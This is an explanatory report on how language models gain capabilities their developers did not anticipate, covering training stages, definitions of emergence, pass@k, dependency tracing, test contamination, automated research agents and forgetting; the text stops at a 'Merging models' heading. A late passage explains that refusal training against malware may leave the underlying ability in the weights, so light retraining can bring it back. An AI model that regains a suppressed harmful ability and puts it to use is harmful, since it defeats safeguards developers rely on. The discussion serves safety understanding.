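# How AI systems built on earlier models gain capabilities their developers did not anticipate

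## How language models are built, and what "emergent" means

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents all run on such models. Developers seldom build one from scratch. They reuse the numbers inside an earlier model, train on text that earlier models generated, or reuse datasets, grading programs and code. Some of the resulting systems turn out to do things nobody trained them to do, such as adding three-digit numbers or, in the case of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, writing working attacks on software. Tracing where such abilities come from requires knowing what training does to a model and which of several things researchers mean when they call an ability "emergent".

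### Weights, tokens and loss

The adjustable numbers are the model's weights, also known as parameters. They start out random. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the basic exercise in training is to predict each token from the ones before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as a sum over every position in a text:

log P(token | all earlier tokens)

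P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and training increases the sum. Developers usually track the negative of this sum, averaged over tokens, and call it the loss. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69; if it gave a probability of one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. After each batch of text, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

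Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer processes text in layers, each containing several attention heads. For each token, a head computes a score for every earlier token within its range, then mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their scores. One head might carry information about a name to a later pronoun, while another links a closing bracket to its opening one. Each head has its own weights and develops its function during training rather than being assigned one.

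A training run also depends on chance. A number called the seed fixes its random choices, such as the starting weights. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about one ten-billionth had as much effect as redrawing all the weights at random. Researchers can see when an ability arrived by testing a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different moments of training.

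### The stages of training

Commercial laboratories publish little about how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI published nearly everything about its Olmo 3 models, including data, code, checkpoints and scores (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The models come in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

Pre-training comes first and takes most of the time. The larger Olmo 3 model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. This used up to 1,024 processors and took about 45 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the first finished reasoning model. At $2 per processor-hour, the full 56 days would cost $2.75 million.

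The next stage is mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pre-training and post-training, usually with more specialised data and of intermediate length. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering. This was under 2% of the tokens used in pre-training, but it raised the 7-billion-weight model's average score on a set of mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8.

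The mid-training data also included instructions and worked reasoning. When Ettinger and colleagues left these out of a trial mix, the mathematics average was 43.1 instead of 48.7. A base model like Olmo 3's has therefore already seen a good deal of both, although "base model" commonly means a model that has been pre-trained on a large body of text but not yet trained to follow instructions or reason. A further short phase extended the text the model can handle at once from 8,192 tokens to 65,536, but lowered the larger model's mathematics average from 69.7 to 61.4.

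Everything after that is post-training. Olmo 3's developers began with fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case about 2.25 million. The objective is still next-token prediction, but only the tokens of the desired response count toward it. The developers then trained the model on 200,000 pairs of responses, one better and one worse, with an objective that makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one.

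The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and learns from a reward instead of imitating a fixed text. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code, the program runs tests. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that when a program can check the answers, developers don't need to train a separate model to assign rewards, and so avoid that model's errors.

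The update works on groups of answers to the same problem. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If one of eight answers is right, its advantage is 7/8 and each wrong answer's is −1/8. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the weights do not change, so Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups. This kind of training can therefore improve a model on a problem only if the model already solves it occasionally.

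On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight model scored 66.2 after fine-tuning, 70.7 after training on paired responses and 72.5 after reinforcement learning. Another 21 days of reinforcement learning raised its score to 78.1. The extra training improved its score on one test of following precise instructions much more, from 47.6 to 68.1, while its recall of obscure facts fell by a point.

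A gap of a point or two between training recipes can be hard to interpret when each recipe was run only once, because chance can produce a gap of that size. Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training twice on the larger model with different seeds, and the average mathematics scores were 66.8 and 65.4. (Averaging the weights of the two runs gave 69.7.) *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that its mid-trained model kept a lead of about two points on a software-repair test through a short period of reinforcement learning. Because it used a single seed and 20 training steps, the paper concludes only that the lead survived.

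### Why developers have to look for abilities

At every stage the developers choose a network design, data and an objective, but they do not write the model's abilities. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of the verb "bring", which needs an object. Trained models follow this rule although no programmer enters it. Developers have to test a model to find out what it can do, because they cannot tell from its weights, which still look like random numbers when training ends.

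The loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add computation, data and weights, but scores on a particular task can stay near chance through much of that growth and then climb. A laboratory can therefore forecast the loss of a model it has not built without knowing whether that model will be able to translate Persian.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, succeeded and failed in ways its developers did not expect. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that it could write simple Python programs from a description, although nobody had explicitly trained it to generate code. It also failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the network design or the training objective was the cause. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) report in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that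 Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design, later scored above chance on this test once it reached 540 billion weights.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

In its broadest sense, "emergent" describes any property that arises from training rather than design. CSET points out that this covers every ability a neural network has, so the definition doesn't distinguish some abilities from others.

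Wei and colleagues define emergence more narrowly. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Three-digit addition is the usual example. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports accuracy of 1% with 6 billion weights, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes a dispute over whether such jumps are real or result from how researchers score the answers. The size at which an ability appears can also vary between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not, and they suggest better data and differences in design as possible reasons.

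Other researchers call an ability emergent, regardless of the model's size, if its developers did not train for it directly or did not predict it.

These definitions pick out different abilities:

| Case | Arises from training, not design | Absent in small models, present in large | Nobody trained for it or predicted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 answering trivia questions from a few examples | Yes | No: the scores rose smoothly with size | Yes: nobody trained it on the task |
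| Following instructions after fine-tuning | Yes | Yes: the training hurt models of 8 billion weights or fewer and helped at 68 billion | No: this was the purpose of the training |
| OthelloGPT's internal picture of the board | Yes | No: the researchers compared no sizes | Yes: the training data held only moves |

The trivia and instruction cases come from Wei and colleagues, who decline to call the trivia scores emergent. Krakauer and colleagues discuss OthelloGPT, a transformer that researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found that the model contained a representation of which pieces were where on the board.

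Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, criticize defining emergence by what developers expected. They consider two meanings of "not trained for". If it means that the training data held no examples of the ability, then anyone claiming emergence has to show that the examples were missing, and Rogers and Luccioni knew of no method for doing so. If it means only that the developers were unaware of the examples, then training becomes "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". Their example is ChatGPT's plausible but often illegal chess moves, which are unsurprising given how many game records are online.

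Training data seems to have mattered more than size when Chen and colleagues tested several models' coding ability. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems they wrote by hand. GPT models with up to 12 billion weights solved almost none. GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and whose training data was 8% code from GitHub, solved 11.4%.

So Rogers and Luccioni are probably right about where many surprising abilities come from. But a developer who does not know what the data will produce will still be surprised, and that surprise is what matters for safety testing. In this report, an "emergent" capability is one that developers did not train for directly or did not predict, whether or not the data contained examples of it. An "abrupt" capability is one that appears suddenly.

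### The complexity scientists' objection

The word was used in physics and biology before it was applied to language models. Wei and colleagues took it from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. According to *Emergence* (2025), their own paper has been cited more than 5,500 times. Krakauer and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, think Anderson's point was lost when AI researchers adopted the word.

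On their account, a system shows emergence when it becomes possible to describe it in a new, shorter way that leaves out the microscopic detail but still predicts what the system will do. Fluids are the standard example. Describing a fluid at the molecular level requires the position and momentum of each particle, while fluid dynamics uses only a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure. Moving from the first description to the second is called coarse-graining, and it doesn't have to be sudden or surprising.

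Applied to a language model, this means finding a small set of internal variables that explain an ability without reference to the individual weights. Test scores alone can't establish that. Krakauer and colleagues list five signs and expect at least some of them to hold:

- The system takes on a new internal organisation as it grows.
- It goes through something like a phase transition.
- It makes use of compressed internal representations.
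- It develops a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
- What it gains from one task carries over to different ones.

They hold language models to a higher standard for emergence than fluids because the structure comes from a different source. The order in a fluid comes from interactions among simple, similar molecules. They call this "knowledge-out" emergence. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system because training has adjusted every weight separately on a vast store of human text, so an impressive performance may just reproduce that text. A jump in performance doesn't prove emergence either. A program that fails until its author adds the last control loop improves abruptly, but nothing has emerged. They argue that familiar terms such as learning and compression adequately describe most of what researchers label emergent in language models.

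OthelloGPT comes closer to emergence than most examples, since a board position compactly summarizes a long list of moves. They still don't conclude that it is emergent, because another study described the internal model as a large "bag of heuristics" and the evidence that the board representation causes the correct predictions was weak.

Havlík, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, takes the opposite view. He argues that the ability to recognise a cat belongs to the network as a whole. We completely understand the simple arithmetic each artificial neuron does, but nobody can derive the ability from the neurons, so he considers it emergent in the same sense that physics and biology use. This definition is too broad. Rogers and Luccioni accept that language models are emergent in roughly this sense, but add that a small network that sorts reviews into positive and negative is too.

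The stricter test does distinguish between abilities, but hardly anyone has applied it. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, use it as their standard and find that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue remain untested against it. The test also has limited relevance to what a new model might unexpectedly do. An ability to break into computers is equally dangerous whether it rests on a compact internal mechanism or on many special cases, though the difference would matter for guessing how far the ability extends to unfamiliar targets.

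### Measuring rare successes with pass@k

Whether a model can do something depends partly on how many attempts it gets. Codex, a GPT model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on Python code, solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a model is right 2% of the time and its attempts are independent, the probability that it fails 64 times in a row is 0.98^64, or about 0.27. It therefore has about a 73% chance of being right at least once.

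In practice nobody knows the 2% and researchers have to estimate it. Chen and colleagues sample n answers to a problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k answers that contain no correct answer, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share that contain at least one. If 4 of 200 answers are correct and k = 64, the formula gives 79%.

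Putting the observed rate of 2% (4 out of 200) into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 73%, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. Sampling error sometimes makes the observed rate too low and sometimes too high. An underestimate lowers the result by more than an equally large overestimate raises it, so the method gives results that are too low on average. The results of the formula above average out to the true value.

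Researchers calculate pass@k for each problem separately and then average the results, because models with the same overall success rate can have very different pass@k scores. A model that has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt has a pass@64 of 73%. A model that always solves one problem in fifty and never solves the others also has a 2% success rate, but its pass@64 is only 2%.

The measure helps show what post-training adds. *Controllable AI* (2026) argues that fine-tuning mostly draws out and formats abilities from pre-training, and that reinforcement learning on checked answers can't reinforce a correct answer until the model produces one. If a base model seldom solves a problem on the first attempt but usually does so within 64 attempts, it had the basis for the ability before post-training. When answers are short, such as whole numbers, some of those successes will be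 lucky guesses, so someone has to check the working as well.

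## The earlier models, data and methods behind a modern model

The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 from random weights but used earlier models at almost every stage. One model converted PDFs to text for pre-training, and others rewrote mathematics and code for mid-training. During reinforcement learning, Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, graded answers that no program could check. Those models also depended on earlier ones. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) traced such connections through the public documentation of four releases and found 409 earlier models and datasets behind the version of Olmo 3 that follows instructions.

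### Direct and indirect dependencies

A dependency is any earlier model or dataset that shaped a later model. Adhikesaven and colleagues call it direct if it affected the new model's training or weights. Direct dependencies include training data and any model that wrote or filtered that data. The definition is recursive, so if a filter selected the pre-training text, whatever the filter learned from is also a direct dependency.

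An indirect dependency is earlier work that influenced the developers' decisions but was not an input to training. Examples include a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) that helped them choose between trial versions and a published method that they adopted. Routine citations and rival models in a results table don't count.

The same model can be a direct or an indirect dependency. A model that grades answers during reinforcement learning is a direct dependency because its scores change the new model's weights. It is an indirect dependency if it only grades the finished model.

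### How ModSleuth reconstructs the connections

The researchers' system, ModSleuth, runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It works in four steps:

1. It collects a release's official documents, including technical reports, code, and the "cards" that describe models and datasets on download sites.
2. It lists every model and dataset they mention, then works out which names refer to the same thing. "Olmo 3 32B" could mean several checkpoints. If the evidence doesn't settle which, ModSleuth attaches the link to the whole family instead of guessing.
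3. It rereads the documents and records each link with a description of the earlier model's role and a supporting excerpt. It rejects links without evidence. Contradictions go to a separate audit stage, and to a person if that fails.
4. It repeats the process for each model or dataset it has just discovered.

Of the 9,112 links in the full graph, 23.5% had support only in training code or scripts, so someone who read only the technical reports would miss them.

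Checking the graph was harder than producing it. The researchers first tried to build a correct graph by hand, but after many hours on a single model, the graph was still incomplete. They then had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the evidence for each link, search the web for confirmation and mark the link as verified, refuted or unclear. ModSleuth found 1,060 verified links across the four releases. The best of the general-purpose systems they tried, GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt, found 314.

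Nearly all of that advantage came from the two releases with the most complicated training, Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. On DR Tulu, a small research agent, GPT-5.5 Pro found 46 links and ModSleuth found 44. The check tests only whether the reported links are right, not how many are missing. Adhikesaven and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss errors the models share, because Claude models did both the finding and the checking.

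### What the four releases depend on

The figure of 1,060 covers links that ModSleuth found while investigating each release. Adding relevant links from its separate investigations of upstream models and datasets gives 1,654, which break down as follows:

| Kind of link | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: data used for training | 813 | 49% |
| Direct: generating, filtering or otherwise processing that data | 350 | 21% |
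| Direct: reused weights | 28 | 2% |
| Indirect: evaluations and trial comparisons | 360 | 22% |
| Indirect: adopted methods | 103 | 6% |

A search that looked only for reused weights would therefore miss almost all of these links. But the counts don't measure how much each link influenced the model. DR Tulu began as a copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and that one link probably matters more than all its others combined.

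The longest chains, behind Olmo 3, had eight steps. Between 75% and 82% of each release's links led outside the organisation that built it, often to the same few models. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct appeared 70 times as a generator, filter, rewriter or judge of data, DeepSeek-R1 43 times and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 36 times. A quirk in one of these models could therefore appear in releases from several competing laboratories.

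All these numbers are lower bounds because ModSleuth can find only dependencies that developers have declared. Adhikesaven and colleagues picked four unusually well-documented releases, but even in these, a chain stops when it reaches a model whose makers published little. DR Tulu's longest chain is only two steps, partly because little of what lies behind it is publicly documented. A commercial model with no published training details would appear to have no ancestors.

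### Generating and grading: from Claude to DR Tulu

DR Tulu searches the web and writes reports with citations. To build it, Shao, Asai and colleagues (*DR Tulu*, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 worked examples, each containing reasoning, searches and a final answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote most of these examples. It also chose many of the questions by scoring real users' queries from 1 to 5 on how much searching and planning they needed.

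The main text names only GPT-5 as the source of these examples, but according to an appendix, 1,000 of them came from Ai2 Scholar QA, the Allen Institute's tool for answering questions from scientific papers. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the public version ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DR Tulu therefore builds on Scholar QA, which was itself built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

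Scholar QA gathers all its sources before writing, whereas DR Tulu was supposed to search step by step. Shao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 invent a search query for each section of a Scholar QA answer, and interleaved the queries with the papers the section cited. As a result, about 6% of the fine-tuning examples probably combine Claude's writing with search steps from an OpenAI model. The only evidence for Claude's role is Scholar QA's default setting. The software lets users choose other models, and Singh and colleagues had also tested Claude 3.5.

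The next stage, reinforcement learning, also used OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion in a list, and a weighted average of those scores formed the main part of the reward. GPT-4.1 updated the list by comparing the model's latest answers and adding criteria for new strengths and faults, such as copying sources word for word. The training program dropped any criterion on which all the answers scored the same.

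Qwen3-8B averaged 31.9 across four tests with the same search tools, 53.9 after fine-tuning and 65.6 after reinforcement learning. So both the examples and the graders helped raise the score, even though the graders wrote none of the text that DR Tulu imitated.

Developers can also deliberately use a model for its bad answers. *SmolLM3* (2025) describes how Hugging Face, which runs a large site for sharing models, built pairs of better and worse answers without any judge for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. The company took the better answers from Qwen3-32B and the worse ones from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size.

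### Filtering: from Llama to SmolLM3

SmolLM3 also depends on Meta's Llama through FineMath, a dataset of mathematical web pages, although SmolLM3's model card doesn't name Llama as a source. In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) had a Llama model with 70 billion weights score a sample of pages, giving high marks to step-by-step reasoning at school level. They then trained a much smaller model, a classifier, to predict Llama's scores, and used it to score the full collection.

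Hugging Face's *FineMath classifier* describes a model with 118 million weights, trained on a million pages that Llama had scored from 0 to 5. The classifier's documentation lists the scorer as Llama 3, but the paper lists it as Llama 3.1, the sort of discrepancy ModSleuth has to handle. Filtering and removing duplicates and non-English pages reduced the full collection from 6.5 trillion tokens to 34 billion, or about half of one percent of the original.

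In trials, a model trained on the most strictly selected version of FineMath scored twice as high on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, as one trained on an earlier web dataset, and six times as high on MATH, which has harder competition problems. SmolLM3 trained on FineMath from the start, and the share of mathematics in its data rose from 3% to 13% over pre-training.

Llama's scores helped determine which pages SmolLM3 was trained on, without Llama having to write any of the training text. This is also true of much of SmolLM3's ordinary web text, which came from FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational pages. The pages were filtered with Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, which was trained on 450,000 Llama scores.

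### Rewriting text and reading PDFs

Developers also use models to improve text they already have. The Allen Institute used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to rewrite computer code for Olmo 3's mid-training. It later built the experimental RL-Zero models from Olmo 3's checkpoints and data. The RL-Zero documentation does not mention the Qwen model, and Adhikesaven and colleagues found the connection only by tracing the data back to mid-training.

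Scientific papers pose a different problem, because a PDF stores the position of text on a page but not its reading order. Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues (2025), in *olmOCR*, trained a model with 7 billion weights to transcribe each page's text, tables and equations in order. The model converts a million pages for about $190. Some of Olmo 3's academic text came through this system, so any equation it misread entered the training data with errors.

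Improving a model's training data can help more than adding to it. After mid-training, the larger Olmo 3 model averaged 69.7 on mathematics tests, against 53.9 for its predecessor Olmo 2, although it had trained on fewer tokens (5.7 trillion rather than 7.1 trillion). Ettinger and colleagues credit the gain largely to a heavier emphasis on science and mathematics in the data. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from text that models had rewritten.

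### Test questions in the training data

Reusing datasets can also carry test questions into training without anyone noticing. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, used AI agents to trace the origins of 83 popular post-training datasets, producing a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links. They found test questions in 19 datasets.

Caco-1.3M is a mathematics dataset that includes two other datasets containing problems from Omni-Math, a set of olympiad problems for testing models. Its makers did not include Omni-Math itself, but Caco-1.3M still ended up with 37.95% of the test. A model trained on it might seem to have become good at olympiad problems when it had already trained on many of the ones in the test.

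The usual defence is to search the training text for long runs of words that also appear in a test. Ben Allal and colleagues did this for FineMath, looking for matching sequences of 13 tokens. The method is precise and takes little compute, but it misses reworded problems. Li and colleagues argue that tracing a dataset's origins works better in such cases, because rewording a problem doesn't change where it came from. Origins can be traced only if somebody recorded them, however, so it makes sense to use both methods.

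Other overlaps are harder to classify. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 on instructions with constraints drawn from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and then reported the model's IFEval score. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on data derived from SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and reported the model's score on that test as a headline result. For another model, Nemotron-Cascade, NVIDIA removed fine-tuning examples from every software project that appears in the test. Adhikesaven and colleagues call such overlaps "structural coupling" and note that many involve no leaked test answers.

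A filter can favour a test without containing any of its questions. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which reused FineMath's classifier for its own dataset, says the level of mathematics the classifier selects for "directly caters to GSM8K and MATH". FineMath's large gains on those two tests are real, but they may overstate how much it would help with other mathematics.

Rogers and Luccioni demand proof that a supposedly emergent ability had no examples in the training data. Dependency records can't provide that proof because they are incomplete, though they can sometimes prove that examples were present.

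### Related judges and hidden licence terms

During Olmo 3's post-training, Qwen3-32B generated answers for the model to learn from and judged the model's answers in reinforcement learning. Earlier research that Adhikesaven and colleagues cite found that language models tend to favour their own writing. If Qwen3-32B does so, Olmo 3 could earn reward for sounding like Qwen as well as for being right.

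Because the training compares each answer with its group's average, a judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount does no harm. A judge that gives higher scores to a certain style would still push the model towards that style. If a related model then graded the final tests, the score would rise, and nobody could tell from it how much of the increase came from style. Adhikesaven and colleagues did not measure any such effect in Olmo 3, so for now this is only a plausible risk.

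Developers can also lose track of licence terms along a chain of models and datasets. Meta's Llama 3 licence forbids using "any output or results of the Llama Materials" to improve other large language models, apart from Llama 3 and models derived from it. FineMath has a permissive licence, and a developer who checks only that licence will not see Meta's restriction. *EngGPT2* (2026), for instance, lists the permissive licence and describes FineMath's filter as trained on "annotated web samples", without naming the annotator. It is an open legal question whether scores used to train a filter count as "output" used to improve a later model.

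Some developers avoid the issue. The Allen Institute used Qwen3 instead of Llama when it repeated a published recipe for rewriting mathematical text. When it reused the reasoning examples in an NVIDIA dataset, it kept only those that DeepSeek and Qwen models had produced without any use of Llama.

### Published methods and shared code

Laboratories borrow techniques from each other as well as data. Hugging Face based SmolLM3's network design on Llama's. It also adopted methods for stabilising training from Olmo 2 and for handling longer texts from Qwen2.5. From Llama 3, it took the practice of preventing the model from attending across unrelated documents packed into the same training sequence. It tested its design changes on trial models the same size as SmolLM3, each trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. A filter trained using Llama had selected the text for these experiments, which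 determined the methods Hugging Face adopted.

DR Tulu's reinforcement learning also builds on earlier work. Shao and colleagues started from GRPO, a published algorithm for reinforcement learning on groups of answers, and Open-Instruct, the Allen Institute's existing training code. They added at least four refinements from other groups' papers. One stops the model from learning to predict the text its search tools return.

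A borrowed method can make it practical for a laboratory to give its models an ability, even if the laboratory could not have worked out the method itself. One good method can also raise the performance of many models at about the same time. A method doesn't bring specific knowledge with it the way a dataset can.

### Models that help build their successors

Earlier models now do some of the research as well. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, which are models with software that lets them edit files, run programs and read the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked.

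This figure measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed idea adds a full workday to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that the number shows how much work OpenAI hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

OpenAI's other measures also need some care:

- **Spending.** The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day by mid-August, at the prices customers pay. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that a steep rise in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending can rise because a model costs more as well as because it does more work.
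- **Experiments.** The number per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's supply of computing power also grew significantly over that time.
- **Success at tasks.** Agents generally succeeded more often in July than in January. An automated classifier did the judging, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

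OpenAI concludes that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning makes up a tiny share of what the agents write. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to rise as fast as these measures, because the work that is hardest to automate will increasingly slow the rest.

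None of these figures measures how much the agents will improve the next model. OpenAI's *the work now within reach* suggests only that the agents' work can help improve the company's models and infrastructure. An audit like ModSleuth's could not currently measure the effect either, because none of its 13 types of link, such as "generated by" and "filtered by", covers a model that wrote the training code or ran the experiments. Most of the evidence would be in the laboratories' internal logs anyway.

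## Abilities passed on through reused weights

Few of the links that Adhikesaven and colleagues counted were reused weights, but a model that starts from another model's weights starts with that model's abilities. DR Tulu's developers did not have to train it to write English or do arithmetic, because it started from Qwen3-8B, which could already do both. A model's lineage is the record of which models its weights descend from.

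### Training that starts from an existing model

Fine-tuning follows the same steps as pre-training but starts from the pre-trained weights instead of random ones. The model already predicts most of the new text fairly well, so small changes to the weights are often enough. However, the loss measures only how well the model predicts the new examples, so an update that lowers it may also damage other abilities, such as its ability to use French.

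Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. A cheaper method, the low-rank adapter or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Most of a transformer's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In place of a matrix W, the adapted model uses:

W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they have 131,072 weights in total, 0.8% as many as W. B usually starts as all zeros, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. The product BA is as large as W, but it can change W in only 16 independent directions. Subtracting BA from the adapted weights restores the original model.

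In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Akiba, Shing and colleagues compared the two methods on three models with 7 billion weights each. Shisa Gamma is a general Japanese model, while WizardMath and Abel specialise in mathematics in English. The researchers trained each model on 1,069 school mathematics problems in Japanese, then tested it on 250 others. An answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

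| Model | Japanese maths: before | With adapter | Full fine-tuning | General Japanese: before | With adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 9.6 | 20.8 | 19.2 | 66.1 | 66.4 | 54.5 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 43.2 | 33.6 | 60.1 | 55.9 | 43.4 |
| Abel | 30.0 | 40.0 | 36.4 | 56.5 | 52.8 | 37.5 |

The models trained with adapters did better on the new task than the fully fine-tuned ones and lost far less of their general Japanese ability. About a thousand problems is very little data for adjusting 7 billion weights, so full fine-tuning might compare better with a larger training set.

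Continued pre-training uses much more data. Developers take a finished base model and keep training it to predict tokens, using text from one language or field. Shisa Gamma began as Mistral-7B, a mostly English model. It was then trained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text before being fine-tuned to follow instructions. On the general Japanese tests, Mistral-7B scores 55.7 and Shisa Gamma scores 66.1.

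Developers can also grow a larger model from a smaller one. Every layer of a transformer takes in and puts out vectors of the same length, so a copy of a layer fits anywhere in the stack. Developers repeat some of the trained layers and then continue pre-training the larger model, which saves much of the computation needed to start from random weights. The extra training matters because a layer in a new position receives inputs unlike those it had before. When Akiba and colleagues stacked layers from Shisa Gamma and Abel by a standard recipe, with no further training, the result scored 0 on Japanese maths. An automated search over which layers to include, and how strongly to scale the signals between them, produced a stack of 10 billion weights that scored 36.4. This was higher than either original model's score, but the stack scored 53.2 on general Japanese, lower than either original.

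### What further training removes

A model's average score can hide forgetting, because new correct answers offset lost ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares models' answers to each question before and after training. It counts a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards.

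Luck complicates this on multiple-choice tests, since a lucky guess the first time may become an unlucky one the second. If a test has k options per question, the share of questions that should seem forgotten through guessing alone is:

(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

A model can seem to forget an answer that it had only guessed. The expected rate is the estimated share of questions the model first guessed correctly, multiplied by the chance of a wrong answer later. A model that scores 60% both times on four-option questions would seem to forget about 5% of them by luck. Harmon and colleagues subtracted this amount from the forgetting they measured.

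One study tested almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks and mostly found low to moderate forgetting. Continued pre-training on code or mathematics caused some loss in every subject, and mathematics caused more than code. When developers trained base models to follow instructions or to reason, the models lost the most on questions about culture and general knowledge and improved in mathematics and logic. Larger models tended to forget less.

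The training method also affects how well a model keeps its earlier abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately for each. At the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning did less damage to unrelated abilities. They traced the difference to how far training moved the model's answers on the new task, as measured by the KL divergence. This is the average of log(P_old / P_new) over the original model's answers, where P_old and P_new are an answer's probabilities before and after training. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed.

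They tested this idea most thoroughly on a small image network. After training it on pictures of digits and clothing, they trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. Divergence from the original model accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network, and 71% in the language models. The researchers then worked out which labels would let the small network solve the new task with the least divergence. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to limit forgetting only by keeping the model close to the original, which it does because it can reinforce only answers that the model already produces.

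### Why lost abilities can come back

A model can keep some of the knowledge it appears to have forgotten. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialised in coding might answer a question about American presidents with a few lines of code, sometimes with the answer inside. Putting worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem without changing any weights, so the model still had the information but had become less likely to present it in the expected form. Earlier research they cite similarly concluded that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt but leaves the underlying abilities in place.

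An ability can return after light training if fine-tuning mainly changed when the model uses it. Further training then has to reverse only that change, whereas building the ability may have taken trillions of tokens. The same applies when developers suppress an ability on purpose, for example by training a model to refuse requests for malware. The model then refuses, but the weights that let it write malware may be nearly the same as before.

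Harmon and colleagues did not retrain their models to see which answers came back, so they can't say how much of the forgetting was permanent. A direct test would retrain the altered model alongside a similar model that never had the ability, and compare how much training each needs to learn it. If both need the same amount, the altered model has probably lost the ability.

### Merging models

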